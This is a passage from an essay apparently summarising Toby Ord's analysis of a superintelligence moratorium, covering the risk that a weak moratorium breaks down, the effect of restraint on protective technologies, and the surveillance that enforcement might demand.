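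Ord concedes that computing power could accumulate during the moratorium, and that many developers could gather just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium broke down. Suppose such a hurried race carried a 20 percent risk. If the chance of breakdown were 10 percent, the total risk, including the twenty years of exposure, would be about 8 percent. If the chance were 30 percent, the total would be about 11 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent risk of going ahead at once. A weak moratorium can therefore be worse than none, which is a good reason to develop the means of verification first, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" ask.

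Restraint also affects the other risks because it holds back both AI that could help people design pathogens and AI that could help them develop vaccines, sensors and secure software. A ban on superintelligence alone would hold back fewer of these protective tools than a halt to all AI progress.

A moratorium on superintelligence would not end the time of perils by itself. By Ord's figures, a world without superintelligence would still have to cut its remaining risk about 80-fold. The moratorium would also have to last while computers became cheaper and methods improved. Ord hopes it would get easier to maintain as people came to take it for granted and investors lost interest. But if a small group could build a superintelligence with ordinary equipment, watching a few data centers would no longer be enough, and enforcement would require surveillance much closer to the Panopticon.
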